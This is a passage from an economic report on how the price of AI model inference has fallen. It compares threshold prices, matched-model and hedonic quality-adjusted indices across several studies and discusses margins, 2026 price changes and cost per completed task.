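Using a performance level that customers were already paying for helps guard against choosing a convenient threshold. Many people bought GPT-4 in March 2023 because it was the best model on sale, so its scores are a natural fixed standard. The next table tracks the price of matching those scores on four tests through February 2025, the latest date in the price series, even where the last price cut came earlier. GPT-4 cost $37.50 at the start. HumanEval is a programming test, and Chatbot Arena rates models by asking people which of two answers they prefer.

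| Test | GPT-4's score | Cheapest model with that score | Price per million tokens | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.18 | 17-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | 33% | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 21-fold |
| HumanEval | 67% | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 | 23-fold |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,186 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 | 27-fold |

These rates are much closer together than 9 and 900. They are also above Emberson and Roodman's average, as expected for a level of performance that was new when the series began.

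The 13-fold average has a milder form of the same weakness. It combines new scores, whose prices fall up to 75-fold a year, with older ones, whose prices fall about 5-fold. A study with a larger share of new scores would find a higher average even if the market had not changed.

### The cheapest model and the usual one

Customers have to switch models to benefit from a lower threshold price, and many don't. In Demirer and colleagues' data, most of OpenRouter's tokens still went through closed models, although open models with the same scores were far cheaper.

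The average price people pay can fall much more slowly than the lowest price available, because some people keep using older models. Suppose a model costs $10 per thousand questions, and a year later a new model performs equally well for $0.77. If half of the questions go to the new model and the old one still costs $10, the average price is $5.39, which is a fall of 46%, compared with 92% for the lowest price.

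Staying with the old model can be sensible, because a company has to test a cheaper one on its own work before relying on it. For a customer who spends $20 a month on tokens, a few hours of testing could cost more than the switch would save. The threshold price is what a well-informed customer could pay, so it is useful for judging what has become possible but not for estimating average spending.

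Some customers do get the full benefit of falling prices. To find out how often scientists reuse the datasets in an online archive, CatalystNeuro needed a model to read about 10,000 papers. In August 2026 that cost a little over $100, about a cent a paper, with a model as capable as the best ones of that spring. In March the same work would have cost several thousand dollars. The firm had planned to have a model read only a sample of the papers, but could now afford to have it read them all.

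CatalystNeuro also found that the price of reaching one level of the Artificial Analysis index fell from $1.22 per task in February to $0.022 in August, a 56-fold drop in under six months. The July cut in Luna's price probably explains part of that, and half a year is too short to establish a trend.

The price of having a model read a book should fall more slowly than any of these, because a newer model can answer an exam question with less reasoning but still has to process every page of a book. Reading the 90,000-word book cost $3.60 at GPT-4's launch price and costs 1.2 cents with GPT-6 Luna. That is a 300-fold fall in three and a half years, or about fivefold a year.

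## Price indices that adjust for quality

In Emberson and Roodman's study, the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score fell 13-fold, or 92%, a year. Measuring price changes across the whole market requires an average, and the published averages fell much more slowly, by 7% to 71% a year.

Part of the difference comes from old models that stay on sale. A careful shopper switches as soon as a better and cheaper model appears, but the old one usually stays listed at its old price, so it still counts in an average. Some parts of the market may get no better or cheaper model all year.

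### Three models and three answers

Suppose a market has two models, A and B, and a third, C, is released a year later. Each model has a capability score and a price per million tokens.

| Model | Capability | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| B | 3 | $10.00 | $8.10 |
| C | 4 | Not on sale | $4.00 |

A matched-model index follows the price of each existing model. A's price stayed the same and B's fell by 19%, so the geometric mean of the price ratios is √(1.00 × 0.81) = 0.90, and the index falls by 10%. C doesn't affect the index because it had no price in year 1 to compare with.

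The threshold price of a capability of 3 fell 60%, from $10 to $4, because C is now the cheapest model that reaches it. The threshold price of a capability of 1 didn't change, since A is still the cheapest model on sale. A capability of 4 had no price in year 1.

A quality-adjusted index uses all five prices. The average price (again a geometric mean) rose 1%, from $3.16 to $3.19, while average capability rose from 2 to 2.67. In this market, one more point of capability goes with about double the price, so the extra two thirds of a point would normally raise the price by 62%. Dividing the actual price ratio of 1.01 by the expected ratio of 1.62 gives 0.62, so the price at constant quality fell by 38%.

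The same market therefore got 10%, 38% or 60% cheaper, depending on the measure. The quality-adjusted figure, 38%, is in the middle because it averages C's low price for its quality with the prices of A and B, which changed little.

### The hedonic regression

Economists call this kind of quality-adjusted index hedonic. They estimate the price of extra capability with a regression, which finds the line that best fits the prices:

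log price = constant + β × capability + month effect + error

The constant is the log price of a model with zero capability in the first month. β is the increase in log price for each additional unit of capability. The month effect is the price index, which measures how far the whole line has moved since the first month. The error is the part of the log price that the other terms don't explain, such as a premium for a well-known brand.

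In the three-model market, with years in place of months, β is 0.73 and the effect for year 2 is −0.48. Both are changes in the log of price, so they have to be converted back into ratios. One more point of capability multiplies the price by e^0.73, or 2.1, and a year multiplies it by e^−0.48, or 0.62. A change in the log is close to the percentage change only when it is small. A fall of 0.07 in the log is a price fall of about 7%, but a fall of 0.51 is a price fall of 40%.

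### A 40% fall that came from new models

Zhu estimated an index of this kind from 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, mostly recovered from archived copies of price pages. The measure of capability is a single scale that combines 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. About 500 of the models had both a price and enough scores to enter the regression. The November 2026 revision of the paper gives these rates for January 2025 to July 2026:

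| | Change per year in logs | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average list price | +0.07 | +7% |
| Adjustment for higher capability | −0.58 | −44% |
| Quality-adjusted price | −0.51 | −40% |
| Matched-model index | −0.07 | −7% |

The average model on sale became slightly more expensive, so the whole fall in the quality-adjusted price came from models getting better. The 95% interval for the fall is wide, from 10% to 59% a year.

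The premium for capability also shrank. Zhu re-estimates β over successive 13-month windows. In the version that treats each capability estimate as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost 3.5 times as much in the first window and 1.9 times as much in the last.

Half of the index's total fall came in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered in September. GPT-5 nano alone accounts for 43% of the September drop. Models already on sale moved the index by no more than 0.2% in either month.

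Zhu's central estimate is that quality-adjusted inference prices rose 5% from January to July 2026, though the interval also includes a fall of 17%.

The annual rate depends on the dates chosen because there are so few large steps. Starting one month later leaves out the February drop and lowers the rate from 40% to 35%. Adding August 2026 raises it to 52%, the main result in the paper's first version. Zhu removed August because its prices came from live web pages instead of the archive, and the list of products changed almost completely. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero. The reasons for removing August are good, but Zhu discloses making the decision after seeing the August result and overruling a rule set in advance.

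The index also stops at about the time OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, on July 30. That cut would hardly have affected the matched-model index, because the July regression weighted 295 listings equally, and an 80% cut to one of them lowers the average by about half a percent.

### The same ranking with different gaps

The capability scale is also an estimate. Zhu connects old and new benchmarks through ten benchmarks that were each run on many models from both before and after July 2024. On six of the ten, models from different years scored differently from what their overall capability would predict. Contamination would cause this, but other differences between older and newer models could too. The six include MMLU and GPQA Diamond, the tests used to calculate the best-known threshold prices.

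Removing the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, yet the price fell more slowly:

| How the index treats errors in capability | All ten benchmarks | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Draws 20 plausible values for each model | 40% a year | 29% a year |
| Pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for new models that month | 53% | 30% |
| Takes each estimate at face value | 59% | 32% |

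The first row shows results from the method Zhu chose in advance. It gives the slowest fall in price because the random draws ignore price, which weakens the measured link between price and capability. Zhu doesn't know which method is right for these data. Without the six benchmarks, the intervals in two of the three cases are consistent with no fall in price.

A regression's result depends on the distances between models' capability scores as well as their order. Suppose a different set of benchmarks gives model B in the three-model market a capability of 1.5 instead of 3. The order is still A, B, C, but B now costs ten times as much as A in year 1 for only half a point more, so price and capability are less closely linked. One more point of capability goes with 1.4 times the price instead of 2.1 times. The regression therefore puts a lower value on the improvement that C brought, and the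 quality-adjusted fall in price shrinks from 38% to 25%.

Much the same happened in Zhu's data. In the face-value version, removing the six benchmarks barely changed how much the average model improved, but it cut β from 1.00 to 0.48. Across the three methods, the log rate fell by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.3. The factor of 1.6 applied earlier to Emberson and Roodman's rate is near the low end of that range, so that calculation could understate the effect of contamination.

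### Counting popular models more

Zhu's index gives a model that almost nobody uses the same weight as the most popular one. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) weights each model by the number of tokens customers used on OpenRouter. Its data cover 358 models from February 2024 to October 2026, and its regression also adjusts for speed, maximum prompt length, reasoning and whether the model is open.

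| Measure | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted price, weighted by use | −71% |
| Average price paid | −17% |
| Matched-model index, unweighted | −14% |
| Matched-model index, weighted by use | +11% |

The last figure is positive because two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, launched at promotional prices that later went up.

The average price paid fell much more slowly than the quality-adjusted price, probably because many customers chose better models rather than lower bills. In the three-model market, a customer who moves from model A to model C pays four times as much per token, even though the price of a given quality has fallen.

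OpenRouter's customers change models quickly, though customers elsewhere may move more slowly. Zhang and colleagues found that a typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. The market grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year, so a model could lose most of its share and still bring in about as much money as before.

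List prices changed in only 3.5% of the weekly observations. Sellers mostly let old models lose customers rather than cut prices, so a matched-model index works badly in this market.

### Why statistical agencies follow existing models

The matched-model method can account for better quality if old products get cheaper when new ones appear. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) explain in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* that competition should force sellers to discount an old version by the value of the new features. If the seller of model B had cut its price to $3 to compete with C, the matched-model index would have fallen by 45% instead of 10%.

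Software sellers now often add features to a subscription continuously, so they may have no old version left to discount. The US consumer price index tracks existing software products and does not separately adjust for quality. Barbarino and colleagues, writing for the Federal Reserve, argue that this may have exaggerated a recent jump in inflation.

Prices in the "computer software and accessories" category of a US inflation index had fallen by about 5% a year for 25 years, but between November 2025 and March 2026 they rose at an annual rate of 73%. Part of the rise came from flash drives and blank discs, which the consumer price index includes but the spending category doesn't. Without them, the annual rate was 52%.

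The researchers also compared 117 benchmark results for successive versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini and found an average improvement of 39.4% over roughly the same months. If ordinary software improved by a quarter as much, the category's quality-adjusted prices would have risen at an annual rate of 22%. If it improved by half as much, they would have risen at 1%. Both fractions are assumptions. A higher benchmark score for the model inside a spreadsheet program doesn't measure how much more the program is worth to its user.

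### The OECD's index and a simpler one

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, publishes its own quality-adjusted price index, which covers image and audio models as well as language models. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) reports that prices fell by an average of 80% in two years. Zhu gives the exact period as March 2023 to January 2025, which makes the fall about 58% a year. The OECD's June 2026 update, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, reports that prices for language models alone fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 51% a year.

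The OECD also tries to account for reasoning, which should bring its index closer than list prices to the price of an answer. According to its methods note, *AIKoD data*, the OECD multiplies the output price by a coefficient for reasoning tokens, defined as visible output divided by total output. For a model with four reasoning tokens per visible token, that would multiply the output price by 0.2, when the true cost of a visible token is five times the list price. The OECD presumably divides total output by visible output in its calculations.

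*Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary paper by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), takes a simpler approach, dividing each model's price by its capability score. It uses the launch prices of 21 leading models from March 2023 to March 2026. On trend, prices fell by 24.5% a year before this adjustment and 38.5% a year after it.

The result depends on where the capability scale starts, which is arbitrary. On the original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so GPT-5 counts as 15% better. If the scale started 100 points higher, the scores would be 30 and 50, and GPT-5 would count as 67% better. A hedonic regression doesn't have this problem, because β adjusts to the scale.

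Bontadini and colleagues also left out DeepSeek-R1 because they considered its low price a deliberate move to enter the market. In Zhu's index, R1 accounts for about a third of the February 2025 drop. Customers could buy R1 at that price whatever DeepSeek's motive was, so an index of market prices should include it.

### From 40% to 13-fold

The next table converts the main results to annual rates. The last column shows how many times cheaper something becomes in a year.

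| Source | What it measures | Period | Fall per year | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Lowest cost per question at a given score | 2023–2026 | 92% | 13 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Quality-adjusted price, weighted by use | Feb 2024–Oct 2026 | 71% | 3.4 |
| André and colleagues | Quality-adjusted price, including images and audio | Mar 2023–Jan 2025 | 58% | 2.4 |
| OECD | Quality-adjusted price of language models | Jan 2024–Apr 2026 | 51% | 2.0 |
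| Zhu | Quality-adjusted price, unweighted | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 40% | 1.7 |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Launch price divided by capability | Mar 2023–Mar 2026 | 38.5% | 1.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Average price paid | Feb 2024–Oct 2026 | 17% | 1.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Matched-model index, unweighted | Feb 2024–Oct 2026 | 14% | 1.2 |
| Zhu | Matched-model index | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 7% | 1.1 |

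Emberson and Roodman's rate differs from Zhu's 40% partly because theirs follows the cheapest model and Zhu's follows the whole market. With everything else the same, the lowest token price in Zhu's data fell by 37% a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, slightly less than the market index. Among models above the 75th percentile, it fell by 57%, or 2.3-fold, though that estimate is very uncertain. Following the cheapest model is therefore not enough to produce a 13-fold fall.

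The unit probably matters more. Emberson and Roodman measure the cost of answering a question, so their rate includes savings from models that need fewer tokens. If the price per token fell by 40% and a model needed 80% fewer tokens, a question would become about eight times cheaper. Many newer models use more tokens, but a study that always picks the cheapest option can ignore those. Zhu also tried to measure the price per task across the market, but couldn't tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen.

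Weighting models by use also has a large effect. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu found that quality-adjusted prices fell 86% a year without weighting and 95% with it. The weighted rate is faster than Emberson and Roodman's average, though it covers only one year and one marketplace. The difference between the two rates suggests that weighting explains much of the gap between Zhu's 40% and the 71% that Zhang and colleagues found.

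The difference in periods explains less of the gap between the two estimates than one might expect. Zhu's index fell 59% a year between January and December 2025, before the flat months of 2026. But a version that starts in February 2024, as Zhang and colleagues' data do, falls only 23% a year, and its uncertainty interval includes zero.

The studies also measure quality differently. Emberson and Roodman look at one benchmark at a time, while Zhu combines 64 benchmarks into a single scale and allows for errors in that scale. Without that allowance, Zhu's rate would be 59%. These effects overlap, so one can't add them up to explain the whole gap.

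### Choosing a rate

The matched-model index is the best guide for a company that plans to keep the same model. Based on that index, the company can expect its price per token to fall by roughly 10% a year or not at all. The threshold price is more useful for a company that needs a fixed standard of work and will switch models to get it.

The average price paid is more useful for predicting a typical customer's spending per token. It fell by 17% a year on OpenRouter, but a customer who uses 50% more tokens at a 17% lower price pays about 25% more in total.

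An economist needs a quality-adjusted index to measure how much more AI people are using. If total spending on tokens doubles in a year, the quantity of AI that customers bought rose 2.2-fold using Zhu's matched-model rate, 3.3-fold using Zhu's quality-adjusted rate, and 6.9-fold using Zhang and colleagues' quality-adjusted rate. A 13-fold fall in price would imply a 26-fold rise in quantity, but only if the price of everything customers bought had fallen as fast as the lowest price of achieving a fixed score.

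## Why prices fall and whether they can rise again

A provider can charge less for the same quality of answer if the answer costs less to produce or the provider accepts a smaller markup. Technical savings usually last. A markup can shrink only until the price reaches cost, and it can grow again if competitors leave the market or investors want their money back.

### How each cause lowers the price

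Better chips produce more tokens for each dollar of rent. Epoch AI estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year, which halves the cost of the same work every two years and eight months.

Better serving software gets more tokens from the same chips. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes several examples. The company used its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help rewrite the low-level programs that run on its chips, which cut the total cost of serving by 20%. It also improved the small model that drafts tokens for the main one to check, which raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. OpenAI also spread requests more evenly across its chips, but it gave no figure for that saving.

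Smaller models need less computation for each token. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. Developers also train small models on much more text than they used to. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 3B matched its MMLU score three years later with about 3 billion parameters, at a thousandth of the price. If cost is proportional to size, the difference in size accounts for a fall of more than 50-fold, and other causes account for the remaining factor of just under 20.

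Lower-precision arithmetic reduces the data a chip has to fetch for each parameter. But models tend to make more mistakes as precision falls, so a provider can't keep lowering it.

Competition reduces the markup. Suppose a provider charges $5 for tokens that cost $1 to serve. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for serving, is 80%. A competitor with the same costs could push the price down towards $1, but could not keep it below $1 for long.

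### Separating chips, algorithms and competition

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much each cause contributes. They collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, using the lowest price any host charged for each model. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks, taken from Epoch AI's records, to get the cost of a full run, including reasoning. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a set of competition mathematics problems (AIME for short), and SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software.

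They fitted a regression to each benchmark:

log cost of a run = constant + a × score + b × time + error

The score enters as the log of the ratio of right to wrong answers, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient b is the change in log cost per year at a fixed score. The main sample leaves out any model that cost more and scored worse than an earlier one, because a careful buyer would have no reason to choose it.

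| Benchmark | Models | Prices in sample | Times cheaper per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | All | 53 | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Open-weight | 35 | 4.6 | 2.2–9.6 |
| AIME | All | 42 | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 |
| AIME | Open-weight | 30 | 4.7 | 1.9–11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 13 | 4.7 | 0.7–32.2 |

Gundlach and colleagues put the fall in the price of a given level of performance at 5- to 10-fold a year, but the rate depends heavily on the level. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

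Open-weight models help separate costs from markups, because competition between hosts should keep prices close to the cost of serving the models. The researchers therefore treat the rate at which open-weight prices fall as free of competition effects, and divide it by 1.43 to remove the yearly gain from better chips. This leaves a factor of about 3 a year, which they call algorithmic progress. It includes distillation, lower precision, better serving software and anything else that isn't hardware.

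The next table multiplies the causes back together. The competition figure is the rate for all models divided by the rate for open-weight ones.

| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| **All causes, multiplied** | **5.3** | **11.7** |

Algorithms made the largest contribution on both tests. Competition made little difference on GPQA Diamond but was the second-largest cause on AIME.

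Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. This can happen even while prices fall. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many of them, the best score costs ten times more. Holding the cost of a run fixed cut the rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond by about half. On the other two benchmarks, more than four fifths of the improvement remained.

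### Weak points in the estimate

The samples are small. The interval for SWE-bench Verified includes zero price decline, and the finding that the cost of the best models is rising is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

The figure of 3 also depends on leaving out models that were poor value. When every open-weight model is included, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year. That is less than the assumed gain from chips, so it would mean algorithms got worse. Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers often design models for speed or for skills that a single benchmark doesn't measure. This is reasonable, but it means the figure of 3 describes the best offers rather than the typical open model.

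The method also assumes that the lowest price of an open-weight model is close to its cost. After a reader questioned this in a comment on an earlier version of their study, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues agreed that many hosts set prices with speed in mind. Markups on open models may also have shrunk, since the number of companies on OpenRouter more than tripled in 2025. As hosts gained customers, they could also fill bigger batches. The estimate would count both smaller markups and bigger batches as algorithmic progress.

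The hardware figure also contains a small error. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, which lowers costs by 23%, but Gundlach and colleagues treat this as a 30% fall in cost. Dividing by 1.3 instead of 1.43 raises the algorithmic estimate for GPQA Diamond from 3.2 to 3.5. A larger uncertainty is that hosts often rent their chips, and rents can rise in a shortage even while the chips improve.

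The earlier version avoided the hardware problem by comparing the prices of old and new models in mid-2025, when hosts could run both on the same chips. It put algorithmic progress at 3 to 12 times a year, depending on the method, so the newer figure is at the low end of that range.

### Price cuts and rises in 2026

The study's data ends before the largest price changes of 2026. The table gives input and output prices per million tokens, from Willison, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

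| Date | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| August | Gemini 3.6 Flash | $1.50 / $7.50 | $0.75 / $3.75, until December 31 |
| August 10 | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10, due to rise to $3 / $15 | $2 / $10, rise cancelled |
| September | GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
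| November | Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |
| November | GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |
| December 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 |

OpenAI presented the July cuts as passing on its efficiency gains, but the savings it quantified are too small to explain Luna's 80% price cut. A 20% lower serving cost and 15% more efficient generation together reduce the cost by about 30% at most. Without other savings, Luna's new price would cover its costs only if its gross margin had been at least 71% before the cut. OpenAI may have saved much more on Luna than it disclosed, or given up a large part of its margin.

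The pattern of the cuts suggests that competition played a part. Better serving software presumably made the whole GPT-5.6 family cheaper to run, yet OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20% and left the price of Sol, the most expensive model, unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that cheap Chinese open-weight models had pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. The cuts also came only three weeks after the models went on general sale.

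Eleven days later, Anthropic cancelled the price increase for Sonnet 5 that it had scheduled for September 1. The timing is consistent with a response to OpenAI, although Anthropic's costs could also have fallen.

Google did go through with its increase. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new rates took effect on December 1. The price of a programming request with 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens rose from 9 cents to 18. On its cloud service, Google had given the launch discount as a 50% credit on the bill, so the regular price there never changed. Carbon's API customers had the lower rate for only three weeks, and they now pay the same per token as customers of Claude Opus 5.5.

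Google has scheduled more price increases. It will double the price of Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash on January 1, 2027. From January 12, it will charge 1.25 times the normal input rate to store text in the cache on two Gemini 4 models.

A company can also raise prices by replacing a model with a more expensive one. Gemini 3.5 Flash costs $1.50 per million input tokens, three times as much as Gemini 3 Flash. According to price comparisons by the investor Tunguz, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each cost $5 per million input tokens. Later in the year OpenAI and Anthropic introduced Astra and Fable at $10, and both still cost $8 after the November cuts. Over roughly the same months, the price of each company's smallest model fell to a tenth of what it had been.

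### Whether investors pay part of the bill

If investors are paying for some of the fall in price, as Nils Lehr suggested, prices could rise when they stop. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue.

A loss of that size doesn't prove that tokens sell below cost, because it includes spending on research and training. A company whose prices cover the cost of serving could, in principle, make a profit without raising prices if it stopped training new models, though it would probably lose customers to newer models if it stopped for long. Gross margin is the better test because it leaves out training.

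By that test, Anthropic's prices did depend on investors in 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated its gross margin at −94%, meaning that Anthropic spent $194 on serving customers for every $100 they paid (cited in Huxiu's *我每月花5000元养AI，Anthropic拿走了80%毛利*, 2026). For 2026, SemiAnalysis estimates a margin of about 65% overall and more than 80% on the API. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, put the overall margin for the second quarter lower, at about 44%.

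Anthropic has since published accounts ahead of a planned share sale. Sacra, which analyzes private companies, calculates that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure. That spending covers more than serving customers, but even if all of it had gone to serving them, 42% of revenue would have been left in the third quarter and 52% in the second. These figures aren't gross margins, because Anthropic has other direct costs, but they make it unlikely that the company sells its average token at a loss.

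The accounts also show a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes it largely to computing costs. Sacra's breakdown contradicts this, because $21.9 billion of the loss came from non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing. Without those changes, the loss was about $1.4 billion. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of the year.

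Subscriptions are more likely to be subsidized. Willison was using about $1,000 worth of Anthropic's tokens a month on a $100 plan. At a gross margin of 80%, those tokens cost Anthropic about $200, twice what he paid, though lighter users may make up the difference. Providers can reduce such a subsidy without changing listed prices. In 2026, GitHub, a Microsoft service for programmers, tightened the usage limits on its individual AI plans and stopped accepting new customers for them. It said agents were using far more computing than the plans were designed for.

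### What independent hosts charge

Companies that host open-weight models provide a separate check on whether developers are selling below cost. These hosts don't pay for training, and they have little reason to sell another company's model at a loss for long. When Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3 in July, seven companies offered it on OpenRouter the same day, and Willison found that most of them matched Moonshot's own price of $3 for input and $15 for output. If Moonshot had been selling far below cost, the hosts that matched its price would have lost money.

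Kimi K3's price doesn't show what serving the model costs, because its license requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. That agreement may include a fee or discourage them from charging less.

A developer can charge a very low price and still keep a large margin. Huxiu reports a margin of 70% to 80% for the leading version of DeepSeek V4, one of the cheapest models of its kind. Margins vary widely among Chinese developers, however, and Huxiu reports 18.9% for Zhipu's API business, up from less than 4% a year earlier.

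Hosts and the companies that rent chips to them also have investors. Tunguz (2026), in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, estimates that chip-rental companies receive 28% of the AI industry's gross profit and sellers of inference 24%. These figures don't subtract depreciation, the chips' loss of value as they age, which is probably a rental company's largest cost. If chips become obsolete before the rent has paid for them, the rental companies' investors will have covered part of the cost of the tokens those chips produced.

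On balance, subsidies explain little of the recent fall in API prices. Anthropic's margin rose sharply between 2024 and 2026 while the price of a given level of performance kept falling, and a growing subsidy would have lowered the margin. No comparable 2026 figures are public for OpenAI.

### What could raise prices

The cost of chips is the most immediate risk. Tunguz reports that the price of computing is rising, and Anthropic blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term computing for most of the fall in its third-quarter margin. Anthropic still cut the price of Fable by a fifth in November, so the higher cost reduced its profit rather than raising that price.

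Companies that sell cheap models have less room to absorb such increases. If chips were the whole cost of serving and chip rents doubled, a company with an 80% gross margin could keep the same profit per token by raising its price 20%, while one with Zhipu's margin would have to raise it 81%.

Anthropic has also committed to more than $895 billion in spending, according to Rubio-Licht, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. That $448 billion works out to roughly $105 billion a year, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic needs to grow, but the commitments don't by themselves allow it to charge more. Because idle chips earn nothing, it will have a reason to cut prices if it ends up with more chips than its customers need.

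Open-weight models limit what any company can charge. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that they can do this without winning many customers, because it is enough that customers could switch to them. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, hosts can keep selling that level of performance for roughly the cost of the chips. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that a few old models became more expensive, usually because the cheapest hosts had stopped offering them. By then, a newer model will often do the same work for less.

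This limit is weaker for the most capable models, where customers may have no open alternative.

### Causes that run out

Competition can remove a markup only once. A provider with an 80% gross margin can cut its price fivefold before selling at cost, and one with a 44% margin can cut it 1.8-fold. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues measured, even the fivefold cut equals about a year of price declines.

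Lower precision has a similar limit. Going from two bytes per parameter to half a byte makes a model at most about four times cheaper to serve. Serving software has more room for improvement, but it can't make a chip run faster than its maximum speed. In Erdil's estimates for Llama 3 70B, full use of the chip's arithmetic capacity would make output about six times cheaper. AI models now do some of this optimization, which may bring the savings sooner without changing the limit.

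Chips and smaller models can keep improving for longer. Nobody knows how small a model can be and still reach a given level of performance. The cost of reaching the lowest GPQA Diamond scores has fallen slowly, which suggests that the easiest savings there are gone. Much larger savings may remain at higher scores.

If chips and algorithms together keep up the pace of the open-weight models, about 4.6-fold a year, the price of a fixed level of performance will fall tenfold in 18 months. If only chips keep improving, at 30% a year, the same fall will take almost nine years.

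## The cost of a finished task

A lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper. A new model may use more tokens than the old one, and if it fails, the customer pays for the failed attempt as well as the next one. The cost per task includes every attempt, along with reasoning tokens and repeated input.

### Paying for failed attempts

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, give a formula for the average cost of one correct answer:

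cost-of-pass = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

A model that succeeds 20% of the time needs five attempts on average. At $0.01 an attempt, a correct answer costs $0.05. A model that costs $0.04 an attempt and succeeds 90% of the time needs 1.11 attempts on average. A correct answer then costs $0.044, which is 11% less than with the first model, even though each attempt costs four times as much.

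The formula works only if attempts are independent, meaning that a failure doesn't change the odds on the next try. In practice a model often fails the same question repeatedly because it lacks a fact or a skill. Suppose the 20% is an average over 100 questions, and the model always gets the same 20 right and the other 80 wrong. A correct answer then costs one cent for each of the 20, and retrying will never produce one for the rest.

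Erol and colleagues therefore estimate the chance of success separately for each problem. When hiring an expert would be cheaper than using the model, they count the expert's fee instead and assume the expert is almost always right. If an expert charged $10 a question in the example above, the average cost would be about $8 a question, nearly all of it for the 80 questions the model can't answer.

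They applied this method to models released in 2024 and early 2025. The table shows the average cost per problem when a customer can use the named model or an expert, whichever is cheaper.

| Model | Two-digit addition | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.00005 | $18.58 | $15.33 |
| GPT-4o | $0.0023 | $14.07 | $14.01 |
| o1 | $0.019 | $8.07 | $2.85 |
| o3-mini | $0.0011 | $8.18 | $2.03 |

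For adding two numbers, o1 cost about 400 times as much as the small Llama model and was no more useful. On the AIME mathematics problems, o1 cost less than a fifth as much as the Llama model because it left fewer problems for the expert to solve.

The lowest available cost of solving hard mathematics problems halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. Gundlach and colleagues, citing the same work, give annual declines of 24.5-fold for MATH 500, another set of competition problems, and 3.2-fold for AIME. The expert's fee may explain part of the difference, because a problem that no model can solve stays at the expert's price, and AIME probably had more of those problems.

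A customer can also ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a technique called majority voting. Erol and colleagues found that the gain in accuracy rarely justified the cost. Five attempts cost five times as much as one, but a model that is already right 60% of the time can't be right five times as often.

### The time it takes to check

Cost-of-pass leaves out the work of finding out which answers are correct. A computer can do this for a benchmark, and programmers can often test code automatically, but a summary or a translation usually needs a human reader. Adding the reader's time gives:

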